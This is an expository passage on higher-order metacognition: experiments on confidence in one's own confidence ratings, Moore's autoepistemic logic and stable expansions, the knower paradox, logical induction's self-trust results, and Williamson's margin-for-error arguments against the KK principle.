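*Confidence at the limits of human nested cognition* (Recht, Jovanovic and colleagues, 2022) tested judgments two levels beyond ordinary confidence. Twelve experienced observers, three of whom also wrote the paper, saw two striped patches for half a second and reported which had the wider stripes. The researchers set the difficulty for each observer so that about three in four answers would be right. After each answer, observers rated their confidence as high or low. After every two trials, they chose which of the two ratings better reflected their performance, a third-order judgment, and then rated their confidence in that choice as high or low, a fourth-order judgment. Each observer completed 800 trials, or 400 pairs.

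Choosing the better confidence rating is different from choosing the trial one felt surer about. Someone who guessed and reported low confidence has given a good rating, while a high rating given hesitantly may be a poor one. The observers seem to have understood this, since they preferred a low rating to a high one on 34 per cent of trials on average.

Recht and colleagues found that observers did better on high-confidence trials than on low-confidence ones, as they should if confidence is informative. This gap was wider among the confidence ratings observers chose than among those they declined, as expected if these third-order choices are also informative. The difference between chosen and declined ratings was greatest when observers were confident of their choice, as expected if fourth-order judgments are informative too.

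They also compared each observer with an ideal observer who had the same visual sensitivity. Most people came close to the ideal in their confidence ratings, but fell further short at the third order and further still at the fourth. A few did better at a higher order than at a lower one.

The ideal observer needs only one quantity per trial, the difference in evidence between the two patches. Suppose it reports high confidence whenever the difference exceeds 1. If the difference is 0.2 on the first trial and 1.1 on the second, it reports low confidence and then high. The first value is 0.8 from the cut-off and the second is 0.1 from it, so the observer chooses the low rating as the better one. For the fourth-order judgment, it reports high confidence if the gap between those two distances, 0.7, exceeds another cut-off.

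Recht and colleagues explain why people fall short of this by assuming that each re-evaluation adds random noise. In their preferred model, some of the noise degrades the evidence and so affects every later judgment, while the rest affects only the current answer. The data barely favour this model. After correcting for chance, the researchers estimated a 0.38 probability that it was the most common pattern among observers, against 0.33 and 0.29 for two rivals. If the three models were equally good, each would have a probability of 0.33.

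Ten observers returned for a follow-up experiment with the formats swapped, so that they compared two trials at the second order and gave a rating at the third. Noise depended more on the format than on the order. Comparing two trials is difficult at any order, perhaps because it strains working memory, and this probably explains part of the drop between second- and third-order judgments in the first experiment.

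### A possible shortcut

Sherman and Seth (2024), in *Knowing that you know that you know?*, found a weaker effect in 30 people without special experience. The researchers presented each dot comparison as an exam. Participants predicted their grade, from A to D, and after two exams had to pick the one where their prediction better matched the result. They were right 68 per cent of the time. AUROC2 was 0.04 higher on the exams they picked, but the M-ratio was no higher.

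Sherman and Seth suspected that participants were simply picking the more extreme grade, since people hesitate less over an A or a D than over a B or a C. When the researchers kept only pairs in which both grades were B or C, the difference in AUROC2 disappeared. In memory experiments, people likewise trust their predictions of recall more when they predict 0 or 100 per cent than when they predict a value in between.

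Participants still picked the better match 60 per cent of the time when both grades were the same, but this doesn't prove that they were judging their confidence. Given two exams with a predicted A, a participant only has to sense which answer is more likely to be right, which is ordinary confidence on a finer scale than the four grades.

Sherman and Seth also reanalysed the data from Recht's observers. Again, the M-ratio did not differ reliably between chosen and declined ratings. AUROC2 did differ, but not significantly when only pairs with the same rating were compared. This last result is weaker evidence for a shortcut than it may seem, because the difference only shrank from 0.05 to 0.04, while its margin of error grew about threefold, as expected with only 12 observers and fewer pairs.

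Zheng, Recht and Rahnev (2023), in *Common computations for metacognition and meta-metacognition*, tested more directly whether third-order judgment is just finer-grained confidence. Their 36 participants judged which of two squares had more dots. In one condition, they rated their confidence from 1 to 4. In the other, they rated it as low or high and then said whether they were certain of that rating. If both methods draw on the same information, a "high" rating should behave like a 4 when the participant is certain of it and a 3 when uncertain, and a "low" rating should behave like a 1 when certain and a 2 when uncertain.

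The two-step and four-point ratings gave similar results. In the two-step condition, the M-ratio was 0.96 when people were certain of their ratings and 0.46 when they were not. Sorting the four-point ratings into the same categories gave M-ratios of 0.98 and 0.45. Accuracy and response times also matched, and the extra question added no detectable noise.

The wording of that question may have produced some of the similarity. People who had reported high confidence were asked whether they were absolutely confident or just had a strong feeling of being right. Sherman and Seth point out that people could have understood this as a request for a more precise rating. Zheng and colleagues reply that the results were the same for participants who did the two-step condition first, before seeing a four-point scale. But those participants could still have inferred such a scale from the question itself.

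### A judgment about a judgment, or one signal read more finely?

Recht and colleagues conclude that people have a general ability to evaluate their own thinking, and can also use it to evaluate those evaluations. They argue that it is unrealistic to expect a separate, higher brain region for each further order of judgment, so the same mechanism probably works repeatedly. On the other reading, the brain has one signal of how strong the evidence is, and with each question people compare this signal with finer cut-offs, without ever judging another judgment.

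Above-chance performance cannot settle the matter, because the ideal observer scores above chance at all four orders by comparing a single number with successive cut-offs.

Confidence ratings are usually noisier than the decisions they concern. Some researchers have taken this as a sign that a separate system produces the ratings, but the extra noise may arise because the ratings require more precision. An ordinary decision only requires people to say which of two squares has more dots, while a confidence rating also requires them to judge how strong the evidence is. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) therefore gave 319 people first-order decisions that required the same precision as confidence ratings. For example, someone who knows that the left square is three times as likely to have more dots should answer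 "right" only if the evidence is strong enough to overcome those odds, which takes about as much evidence as answering "right" with 75 per cent confidence. The two kinds of judgment were about equally noisy. Extra noise in confidence ratings is therefore poor evidence for a separate system, although two separate systems could also happen to be equally noisy.

Other findings suggest that confidence draws on more than the evidence behind the decision. People often realize that they have just made a mistake, which is hard to explain if they consult only the evidence that led them to it. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, propose that people infer how well they did from partly separate information, including their own action, much as they would judge someone else's performance. Evidence that arrives after the decision could also explain why people notice errors,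 but Fleming and Daw argue that only their account explains why making a response can change confidence. They do not claim that every confidence report works this way.

Past experience may be another source. Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025), in *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, suggest that the brain combines a current estimate of how noisy a perception is with a learned expectation of how noisy such perceptions usually are. In Bayesian terms:

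p(uncertainty | estimate) ∝ p(estimate | uncertainty) × p(uncertainty)

The last term, the learned expectation, can be wrong. Winter and Peters showed in 2022 that mistaken expectations about the noise in peripheral vision could explain why people's confidence in what they see there does not match their accuracy.

Such a mismatch could help distinguish the two readings. Experimenters could show patches at the centre and edge of vision, collect confidence ratings from 0 to 100, and compare trials with equal confidence. Suppose confidence is a good guide to accuracy at the centre but a poor one at the edge, and participants have had feedback on both. If they then trust their central ratings more, they must be using something besides the confidence signal, since that signal is the same in both places. If they trust both equally, one signal is enough to explain their judgments. It would also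 count against the one-signal reading if brain stimulation impaired third-order judgments but left equally fine-grained confidence ratings intact, or if practice at judging one's confidence in vision also helped with memory.

For quick visual decisions, the evidence so far favours a single signal, and observers need no concept of self beyond what it takes to understand the question. Judging exam performance is different. Händel and Fritzsche, whose work Zheng and colleagues cite, found that low-performing students overestimated their results but knew that they were poor at estimating them. These students had a belief about themselves that they could not have got from a momentary signal, however precisely they read it.

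### What a further judgment is worth

Even an ideal observer learns less from each further judgment. If it is right 76 per cent of the time and rates half of its answers as high confidence, signal detection theory implies that it will be right on 88 per cent of those and 64 per cent of the rest. If it also marks the half of its ratings it is more certain of, it gets four groups of answers, which are right 93, 82, 70 and 56 per cent of the time. The confidence rating changes the estimated chance of being right by 12 points, and the judgment about that rating changes it by only 5 to 8 more. All the judgments draw on the same evidence, so each one can add only information that the earlier ones did not capture.

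People lose more than this because they add noise. Recht and colleagues calculate that experimenters would need up to 8,000 trials to tell an ideal observer from a random one as precisely at the fifth order as at the third. Task difficulty matters too. If the task is too hard, people have little evidence to re-evaluate, and if it is too easy, there are few mistakes to find.

A further judgment can change what someone does only if it moves their estimated chance of being right past the point where another action becomes better. With the payoffs from the monkey example (1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, 0.2 for declining), answering is better than declining only when the chance of being right is above 60 per cent. With confidence alone, the ideal observer should always answer, since even its low-confidence answers are right 64 per cent of the time. The extra judgment lets it pick out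 a group, about a fifth of all answers, that is right only 56 per cent of the time. Answering these yields 0.12 on average, so it should decline them and gain 0.08 each time. If the payoff for declining were 0, answering would be better whenever the chance of being right was above 50 per cent, and the extra judgment would change no decisions.

A four-point confidence scale would bring the same gain. An extra level is worth more when it adds information that confidence lacks, such as why confidence is low. Recht and colleagues, citing work by Zylberberg and Yang, distinguish too little evidence from evidence that is too noisy. A driver may be unsure of a road sign because they only glimpsed it or because the fog was thick. Looking longer helps after a glimpse but not in fog, so the driver needs to know why they are unsure.

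A further judgment can also improve the confidence ratings that other people rely on. In *Improved realism of confidence for an episodic memory event*, Buratti and Allwood (2012) asked people questions about a video they had just watched and had them rate their confidence in each answer. The participants then adjusted the ratings they thought needed changing, which made their confidence more realistic. They may have improved their ratings partly by reconsidering their answers rather than the ratings.

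What people learn about their confidence in one area applies only partly to others. Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, compared confidence in tasks of vision, general knowledge, memory for events and executive function (planning and similar skills). People who were more confident than others on one task tended to be more confident on the rest, but the correlations were only between 0.21 and 0.39. So someone who discovers they are overconfident about history has some reason to doubt their confidence in chemistry, but would do better to check it separately.

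## A reasoner that draws conclusions from its own ignorance

People without an elder brother usually know that they have none, although few have looked for evidence. The computer scientist Robert Moore explained how in a 1983 paper, which Moore, Croft and colleagues (1985) reprinted in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*. He believed that he would know if he had an elder brother, and he knew of none. His parents had not casually mentioned that he had no elder brother, and he had not worked it out from other clues.

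Hampton's monkeys also responded to a gap in memory, by declining a test, whereas Moore's reasoner uses such a gap as a premise for a conclusion about the outside world. Logicians study this kind of reasoning in ideal agents, which never make a logical mistake and have unlimited time. For such agents, logicians can prove how much each further level of self-knowledge adds.

### The knowledge operator

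The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka laid the foundations for this work in his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. In his notation, Kp means the agent knows that p. The agent knows p if p is true in every possibility that its information leaves open.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who can hear her yard but not see it. When the hen is in the yard, it clucks constantly, while the dog never barks there. Today there is a hen and no dog. Zoe could be hearing a hen alone or a hen with a silent dog. She knows there is a hen because both possibilities include one, but she doesn't know whether there is a dog because only one possibility includes a dog.

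Three principles describe what an ideal agent knows about its own knowledge (→ means "if … then", and ¬ means "not"):

- Truth: Kp → p. Whatever the agent knows is true.
- Positive introspection: Kp → KKp. If the agent knows something, it knows that it knows it.
- Negative introspection: ¬Kp → K¬Kp. If the agent doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't.

Zoe satisfies all three. She would hear the same clucking with or without a dog, so in both possibilities she knows about the hen and is unsure whether there is a dog. She therefore knows that she knows about the hen and that she doesn't know whether there is a dog.

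Logicians call the resulting system S5. It also includes the assumption that the agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, which no real person does.

### Why a third level adds nothing

Kp implies KKp by positive introspection, and KKp implies Kp by truth, so the two are equivalent. Likewise, ¬Kp implies K¬Kp by negative introspection, and K¬Kp implies ¬Kp by truth, so these are also equivalent. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare use the term "reduction law" for this kind of equivalence between a longer string of operators and a shorter one.

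Applying these two laws from the left shortens a longer string. "The agent knows that it knows that it knows p" is KKKp, which reduces to KKp and then to Kp. "The agent knows that it knows that it doesn't know p" is KK¬Kp, which reduces to K¬Kp and then to ¬Kp.

The same holds for strings that include a second operator, M, where Mp means that p is possible for all the agent knows. For example, MKp means that, for all the agent knows, it knows p. If it didn't know p, it would know that it didn't, and could rule out the possibility that it did. So MKp is true only if Kp is. *A New Introduction to Modal Logic* (Hughes and Cresswell, 1996) gives the general rule for S5 that all but the last operator in any sequence of these operators can be dropped. At most six distinct forms remain: p, Kp, Mp and their negations.

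Zoe's yard shows why this works. She has the same information in every possibility she can't rule out, so her knowledge is the same in all of them, and she has nothing left to discover about what she knows. The third agent in the boiling-point example benefited from learning how often its sense of knowing was right. An S5 agent's sense of knowing is always right, so it has nothing to gain from learning this.

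The second level still matters because K¬Kp follows from ¬Kp only with negative introspection. An agent without that ability could fail to know something and have no information about the failure, so it could not reason from its ignorance as Moore did. The reduction also applies only to an agent's knowledge of its own knowledge. Zoe's neighbour may know that there is no dog without Zoe knowing that the neighbour knows.

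### Stable expansions

Moore based his own system, autoepistemic logic, on belief instead of knowledge. Its operator L means "I believe", so Lp means "I believe that p". He started from three conditions that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker had proposed for the beliefs of an ideally rational agent:

1. The agent believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs.
2. If it believes p, it also believes Lp.
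3. If it does not believe p, it believes ¬Lp.

Stalnaker called such a set of beliefs stable because the agent can draw no further conclusions from it. But a stable set may contain beliefs that nothing supports. An agent with no premises could believe that the moon is hollow, and everything that follows from that, and still meet the three conditions.

Moore therefore added that every belief must follow from the agent's premises together with the facts about what it does and doesn't believe. If A is the set of premises, a set of beliefs T is a stable expansion of A when

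T = all logical consequences of A ∪ {Lp : p is in T} ∪ {¬Lp : p is not in T}

T appears on both sides, so the agent can't build it up one conclusion at a time. A conclusion drawn early from not believing something might be wrong by the time the agent has finished. It is easier to treat the definition as a test. We guess a complete set of beliefs, list what it contains and what it lacks, add that list to the premises, and work out all the consequences. If the consequences are exactly the beliefs we guessed, the set is a stable expansion.

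Let b stand for "I have an elder brother". Moore's premise is b → Lb, "if I have an elder brother, I believe that I do". If we first guess that the agent doesn't believe b, the list includes ¬Lb. Since b would make Lb true by the premise, the agent concludes ¬b, which agrees with the guess.

If we now guess that the agent does believe b, the list includes Lb, and the premise is true whether or not there is a brother. Nothing supports b, so this guess fails. The premise therefore has exactly one stable expansion, in which the agent believes that it has no elder brother.

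Suppose the agent then learns b, perhaps from a birth certificate. Its premises are now b → Lb and b, so every stable expansion must contain b and therefore Lb. The agent had concluded ¬b from ¬Lb, which it no longer has, so it withdraws ¬b. In ordinary logic, new premises can add conclusions but never remove any. Logicians call reasoning nonmonotonic when new premises can remove conclusions.

An agent that has the premise b → Lb but lacks negative introspection can't infer ¬b. It treats Lb as a sentence that might be true or false, and the premise is compatible with either. Both agents have stored the same fact, but only the one with negative introspection can conclude that it has no brother.

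Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle published a similar logic in 1980, but it lacked Stalnaker's second condition, positive introspection. Their agents knew everything about what they did not believe but might know nothing about what they did believe. Such an agent could consistently accept both p and "I don't believe p", which sounds absurd when anyone says it of themselves. Moore's logic includes the second condition, which rules out this combination.

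### How good is the premise?

Moore distinguished this kind of reasoning from default reasoning, which relies on what is usually the case. If most MIT graduates were eldest sons, Moore, an MIT graduate, could conclude that he was probably one too, but he might be wrong even if the generalization were true. The argument about the brother is stricter because its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Moore would still withdraw that conclusion if he learned he had a brother, because "I believe" would then refer to a different set of beliefs, just as "I am hungry" can be true before lunch and false afterwards.

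Even specialists can easily miss the distinction. In *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning*, Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński argue that Raymond Reiter's well-known logic of defaults actually formalized statements of Moore's kind.

The logic leaves out what the agent should learn from having been wrong. Before Moore learned that he had an elder brother, "if I have an elder brother, I believe that I do" was false, because he had a brother and did not believe it. Once he believes it, the sentence is true. Each stable expansion describes the agent's beliefs at one time, so it contains no record of the mistake. A sensible person would remember the mistake and become less sure that they would know if they had an elder sister.

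The premise "I would know" is a claim about how complete one's knowledge is, and the strength of the conclusion depends on it. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people have an elder brother, and 99 per cent of those 400 know about him. Of the 604 people who know of no elder brother, only 4 have one, or 0.7 per cent. Suppose also that 400 of the 1,000 have a second cousin living in their town, but only 30 per cent of those 400 know it. Of the 880 people who know of no such cousin, 280 have one, or 32 per cent. "I would know" is therefore a good reason to rule out a brother but not a cousin. An agent that can tell these cases apart knows something about the reliability of its own knowledge, as the third agent did. An agent modelled in S5 doesn't need to know this, but only because S5 assumes perfect self-knowledge from the start.

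A flight database that answers "no such flight" whenever it finds no entry doesn't need to represent its own beliefs, although it seems to reason like Moore's agent. It follows a rule that its programmers chose. Moore's agent has the premise as a sentence among its other beliefs, so it can infer the premise from something else, or accept it for brothers and reject it for cousins. The agent therefore needs metarepresentation, which the monkeys did not, but it needs very little concept of self. L refers to whatever set of beliefs it occurs in, so the agent doesn't need to picture itself as a person with a family and a past.

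A real agent also has limited time. Moore presents his logic as the standard that such agents should approach as their time and memory increase. *Reasoning Situated in Time I* describes a program that solves the brother problem in real time. The program treats "now" specially because it may conclude at one moment something it had not concluded the moment before, and it can correct the contradictions that result.

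### Two expansions, or none

The premise about the brother has one stable expansion, but other premises about one's own beliefs have several or none.

The premise Lp → p means "if I believe p, then p is true". One guess is that the agent does not believe p. Its list then includes ¬Lp, which gives it no reason to believe p, so the guess passes the test. The other guess is that the agent does believe p. Its list then includes Lp, and p follows from the premise, so this guess passes too. The premise therefore has two stable expansions, and in the second the agent's only reason for believing p is that it believes p.

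A driver who trusts all their own beliefs could decide that a bridge can carry a lorry and then cite that decision as proof. More generally, as Moore notes, an agent that assumes it is infallible may end up believing anything. Other logicians have proposed stricter definitions that exclude such groundless beliefs.

Every stable set of beliefs contains Lp → p for every p, because the sentence follows from p if the agent believes p and from ¬Lp if it doesn't. It causes trouble only when used as a premise, because it can then support a belief that has no other support. David Israel, who worked with Moore, objected even to the weaker version. Sensible people expect that some of their beliefs are mistaken, much as an author may apologize in a preface for errors in a book while believing every statement in it.

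The premise ¬Lp → p, "if I do not believe p, then p is true", has no stable expansion, either with p or without it. Let p be "my friends will throw me a party tonight", and suppose your friends have decided to throw one unless you expect it. If you don't expect a party, you can work out that there will be one, so you should expect it. But once you expect it, the premise gives you no reason to, because your friends' decision guarantees a party only if you don't expect one.

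Nothing is wrong with the friends' plan, and a neighbour who knows about it and knows whether you expect a party can easily reason about it. Only you have difficulty, because your belief affects what you are trying to predict. An agent that reasons perfectly about its own beliefs may therefore have no acceptable set of beliefs to adopt.

### Mistaking a false belief for knowledge

Moore had a good reason to use belief rather than knowledge. Negative introspection is plausible for an ideal agent's beliefs, since the agent can look through them and find that p is missing. Knowledge also depends on the outside world, which the agent can't check by introspection.

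Maya is sure that her train leaves at 10:15, but the railway moved it to 10:05 last night. Her belief is false, so she doesn't know that the train leaves at 10:15. Negative introspection would require her to know that she doesn't know this, but she believes that she does, and she couldn't discover the mistake by examining her own mind. Moore points out that agents can reflect directly on what they don't believe, but not on what they don't know.

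Zoe had the same information whether or not there was a dog, but Maya's case is asymmetric. If the train did leave at 10:15, she would know it. As things are, she doesn't, yet she can't tell the two situations apart. This asymmetry also keeps strings of operators from collapsing, since for Maya ¬Kp is true and K¬Kp is false. The extra K makes a practical difference, because a traveller who knows that she doesn't know the time will check the timetable, while Maya won't and will miss her train.

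Some philosophers also reject positive introspection, because they think people can know something without knowing that they know it. Israel proposed a more modest ideal for belief, under which an agent may overlook some of its beliefs but never believes that it lacks a belief it has. This is closer to how people are, but it gives the agent less to reason from. For example, an agent that may fail to notice that it lacks a belief can't always complete the argument about the brother.

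### The knower paradox

Negative introspection fails because the agent can be wrong about the world. Even an agent that makes no mistakes faces a different limit if it can refer to its own sentences.

Kaplan and Montague (1960), in *A paradox regained*, derived it from the puzzle of the surprise examination, in which a teacher announces a test on a day that the pupils cannot know in advance. Grim, in *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower*, describes their paradox as a purified form of that puzzle. A slightly simpler version than theirs uses this sentence:

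D: The agent does not know D.

In any language that includes basic arithmetic, logicians can construct a sentence like D by giving each sentence a number and writing a formula about its own number. The contradiction then takes six steps:

1. Suppose that the agent knows D.
2. Whatever the agent knows is true, so D is true.
3. If D is true, the agent does not know D. This contradicts the supposition.
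4. The supposition is therefore false, and the agent does not know D.
5. But that is exactly what D means, so D is true.
6. The agent can follow steps 1 to 5 as well as anyone, so it knows D. This contradicts step 4.

Step 6 requires the agent to know that whatever it knows is true, which is the principle used in step 2, and to know whatever follows from what it knows. No step uses positive or negative introspection, so giving them up would not help. The agent must lack one of the remaining abilities: knowing that its knowledge is true, drawing every logical conclusion, or referring to its own sentences.

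*Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar* relates the paradox to a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski, who proved that a sufficiently rich language cannot define truth for its own sentences. The same problem arises for knowledge because a sentence must be true to be known.

The usual remedy is to restrict how the agent can refer to its own sentences. In the paradox, "knows" is a predicate that applies to the name of a sentence, and a sentence can contain its own name. In epistemic and autoepistemic logic, K and L are operators, which attach directly to a sentence. A sentence can't contain itself, so D can't be written in either logic. But Grim argues in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower* that using operators is not enough to escape the paradox. The surprise party also suggests this, because autoepistemic logic has no self-referential sentences, yet a premise about the friends' plan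 still leaves the agent with no stable set of beliefs.

Other logicians have kept more of the agent's ability to talk about its knowledge. *A Genuinely Untyped Explanation of Common Belief and Knowledge* (Gorbow, 2025) gives a consistent theory that includes a version of the principle that knowledge requires truth. A theory can therefore avoid the contradiction, but only by changing one of the assumptions that make the six steps look natural.

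### Probabilities instead of knowledge

Knowledge and belief are all-or-nothing for these agents. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) instead describes an agent that gives each sentence a probability and revises that probability as it thinks. The agent can have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without paradox.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this kind of agent. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, because a true mathematical statement follows from anything. The agent would have to be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it. Garrabrant and colleagues wanted an agent that could start by giving a 7 a probability of about 10 per cent and improve that estimate by thinking.

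Garrabrant and colleagues describe the agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents stands for a probability of 70 per cent. A separate process slowly proves theorems, and simulated traders look for mispriced shares. An agent is a logical inductor if no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. Their algorithm meets this condition by combining the possible traders into one each day and finding prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing.

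The traders also correct the agent's confidence. Suppose it keeps giving 90 per cent to a recognizable class of sentences, and only 60 per cent of them turn out to be true. A trader that sells those shares at 90 cents and pays out 60 cents on average makes 30 cents on each. Since no efficient trader can keep doing this forever, the agent must eventually lower its prices for that class. The third boiling-point agent makes the same correction for dates. The logical inductor makes it through the market that sets all its prices, without a separate process for judging its judgments.

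### What the agent believes about its own beliefs

The market is a computer program, and some of the sentences it prices are about what computer programs do. These include sentences about its own prices, such as "on day 500, the price of this share will be above 70 cents".

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the agent learns to assign the right probabilities to such sentences. Suppose a program can efficiently write down a sequence of sentences, one for each day, and each day the agent considers whether the probability it gives that day's sentence lies between 60 and 80 per cent. The agent eventually becomes almost certain that the probability is in this range when it is clearly inside, and almost certain that it isn't when it is clearly outside. This is a probabilistic version of both positive and negative introspection. The agent needs no special concept of self, because it learns to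 predict its own probabilities the way it learns to predict the output of any other program.

The theorem guarantees nothing when the probability lies almost exactly on the edge of the range, and this exception lets the agent avoid paradox. An example is the sentence "today the agent gives this sentence a probability below 80 per cent". At a price of 70 cents the sentence would be true and the share worth a dollar, so traders would buy. At 90 cents it would be false and the share worthless, so they would sell. Over a sequence of such sentences, the price approaches 80 cents, until no efficient trader can tell which side of 80 it is on. The knower had to either know D or not know it, and both led to a contradiction, but the logical inductor can settle on a price in between.

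Nested probability estimates collapse much as nested knowledge does. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the agent's estimate of its own estimate of a quantity approaches the estimate itself. If the agent gives a sentence a probability of 70 per cent and is asked what probability it gives, it will answer very close to 70 per cent. Repeating the question adds almost nothing once the agent has learned the pattern.

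### Trusting one's future beliefs

The agent can also ask how far to trust the beliefs it will hold after more thought. Garrabrant and colleagues have a result about this, which they call self-trust. Suppose the agent now thinks a sentence is unlikely to be true. It is then asked how likely the sentence is, on the condition that next year it will give the sentence a probability above 95 per cent. The agent answers at least about 95 per cent, because it assumes that its future self will have changed its mind for a good reason.

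The reasoner's current probability for a sentence is also very nearly the average of the probabilities it expects to assign later. If it expected its probability to rise from 30 to 60 per cent on average, it would already have moved to about 60.

An agent can trust its future self in general and still recognize a question that its future self can't get right. One example is the sentence "next year the agent will give this sentence a probability below 50 per cent". If the agent supposes that its future probability will be exactly 50 per cent, the sentence must be false, so the agent gives it a probability near zero. If the agent supposes only that its future probability will be extremely close to 50 per cent, it gives the sentence a probability of roughly 50 per cent. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, explains that the result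 gives the agent access to its future beliefs only with limited precision.

This is more than mathematicians who sought certainty obtained. Around 1900, David Hilbert hoped for a logic that could establish its own reliability, but Kurt Gödel and others later showed that strong forms of such self-trust are impossible for a system of formal proof. A logical inductor based on ordinary arithmetic learns to expect no contradiction in proofs of any length it can compute, much as a working mathematician does, but it does not become certain that arithmetic is free of contradictions.

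Nearly all these results describe what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm is inefficient and impractical, and that their guarantees about how quickly it learns are poor. The agent may still be wrong about its own beliefs at any given time, so a separate check on them could be useful. The algorithm also cannot decide what to think about. It can learn that it doesn't know the next digit of π, but it cannot use this to decide whether the digit is worth calculating. In Nelson and Narens's terms, its monitoring is excellent in the long run, but it has no control over where its effort goes.

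## Knowing something without knowing that one knows it

Zoe knows what she knows about her yard because she has the same information in every possibility she can't rule out. Eyesight works differently, because what a person can see changes gradually with the thing they are looking at. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues from this that people can know something without knowing that they know it, so he rejects positive introspection, also called the KK principle. If he is right, then for anyone with imperfect eyesight, knowing that one knows something takes more than knowing it.

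### The unmarked clock

Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, imagines someone looking from a distance at a clock with a blank dial and a single hand. Suppose the hand can point to any of 60 positions, numbered like minutes, and the viewer can't tell neighbouring positions apart. The viewer can then rule out every position except the actual one and its two neighbours.

| Actual position | Positions the reader can't exclude | Does the reader know that the hand is between 16 and 18? |
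|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15, 16, 17 | No, it might be at 15 |
| 17 | 16, 17, 18 | Yes |
| 18 | 17, 18, 19 | No, it might be at 19 |

The reader knows that the hand is between 16 and 18 only when it is exactly at 17. But when it is at 17, it might be at 16 or 18 for all the reader knows, and in either of those positions the reader would not know that it is in this range. So the reader knows that the hand is in this range without knowing that they know it.

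Williamson also calculates the probability, on the reader's own evidence, that they have this knowledge. He takes a person's evidence to be everything they know, and treats the positions it leaves open as equally likely. Three positions remain, and the reader has the knowledge at only one, so the probability is 1/3. If the reader can't exclude h positions on either side, the probability is 1/(2h + 1). With a margin of ten positions it falls to 1/21, or just under 5 per cent, although the reader does know that the hand is in the range. A reader's margin can grow from one position to ten with no change in eyesight if the same dial is divided into 600 positions.

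Real readers are also unsure how wide their margin is. Suppose the reader of the 600-position dial gives a 50 per cent chance to the true margin, which is ten positions, 25 per cent to a smaller margin and 25 per cent to a larger one. A larger margin would leave too many positions open for the reader to know the range. Even if the reader would always know the range with a smaller margin, the overall probability that the reader knows it would be at most 0.25 + 0.5 × 1/21, or about 27 per cent.

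The reader of the 60-position dial can still know that they know something less precise. Whether the hand is at 16, 17 or 18, the reader knows that it is between 15 and 19. So when it is at 17, the reader knows that they know this. Each further "knows that" widens the range by one position on either side, first to 14 to 20. The reader can know that the hand isn't at 47, directly opposite, know that they know it, and so on up to 29 levels but not 30. In S5, the logic of ideal knowers, all these levels would be equivalent.

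### Margins for error

The general argument against KK needs no probabilities. Applied to the clock, it has five premises:

1. Whatever the reader knows is true.
2. The reader learns something by looking. When the hand is at 17, the reader knows that it isn't at 47.
3. The reader's eyesight is imperfect. Wherever the hand is, the reader can't rule out that it is one position further on.
4. Whatever the reader knows is true in every possibility that the reader can't rule out.
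5. If the reader knows something, they know that they know it (KK).

When the hand is at 17, the reader knows that it isn't at 47, and by KK knows that they know this. They can't rule out 18, so by premise 4 they would also know that the hand isn't at 47 if it were at 18. The same reasoning leads from 18 to 19 and eventually to 47. At 47, the reader would know that the hand isn't at 47 when it is, which contradicts premise 1.

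At least one premise must therefore be false. Giving up premise 1 would change what "know" means, and giving up premise 2 would make looking at the clock pointless. Williamson gives up KK. He keeps premises 3 and 4 because he thinks knowledge needs a margin for error, so a true belief that could easily have been false is only a lucky guess.

A real person may read some parts of a dial better than others. Williamson proves in *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry* that more complicated models lead to the same conclusion, as long as each model as a whole favours no direction. For example, if a model includes a reader who sees better near 12 and 6 o'clock, it must also include one who sees better near 3 and 9.

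Williamson also uses margins for error to argue against a broader idea, luminosity. He calls a condition luminous if anyone in it is in a position to know that they are, as seems true of feeling cold. Suppose that a person feels cold at dawn and warm by noon, and warms up too slowly to notice any change from one second to the next. If feeling cold is luminous, the person can know at dawn that they feel cold. That belief is safe from error only if they still feel cold a second later, when they would believe the same thing. Repeating this step leads to the false conclusion that they feel cold at noon.

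In *Luminous Margins*, Weatherson (2004) objects that Williamson uses the wrong form of the safety requirement. *Luminosity Regained* challenges the step from one second to the next. If feeling cold consists partly in believing that one feels cold, the belief can end with the feeling instead of outlasting it and becoming false. This reply is plausible for feelings but helps less with the clock, because whether someone knows the hand's position depends on the hand as well as on their mind.

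### Knowledge as information

Robert Stalnaker and Daniel Greco defend KK by explaining knowledge in terms of information. As Williamson presents the argument, looking at the clock puts the reader in a certain visual state. Suppose that, in normal conditions, people are in this state only when the hand is between 16 and 18. The state then carries the information that the hand is there, much as a fuel gauge carries information about a tank, and the reader can know it. This is true whenever the reader is in that state and conditions are normal, so the state also carries the information that the reader knows where the hand is.

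Defenders of this argument reject premise 3. In every possibility the reader can't rule out, the clock looks exactly as it does now. Even if the hand is at 18 in one of them, the reader is in the same visual state there and can still rule out 19, so the chain of reasoning stops at 18 and never reaches 47.

Williamson replies that what is normal can change, so something can be normal even if it is not normal for it to be normal. For example, when it had only just become normal for women to vote, it was still unusual for this to be normal.

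His more serious objection is that the account makes people too good at knowing their own states. It implies that someone reading the clock knows exactly which visual state they are in, however slightly it differs from the next. The state of a person's body carries exact information about their blood pressure, but they still have to measure it to know what it is. Likewise, a perfect image of the clock in the brain would be of little use to someone who couldn't tell where the hand was in it. Experiments support this objection, since people often don't use all the evidence behind their decisions when they rate their confidence.

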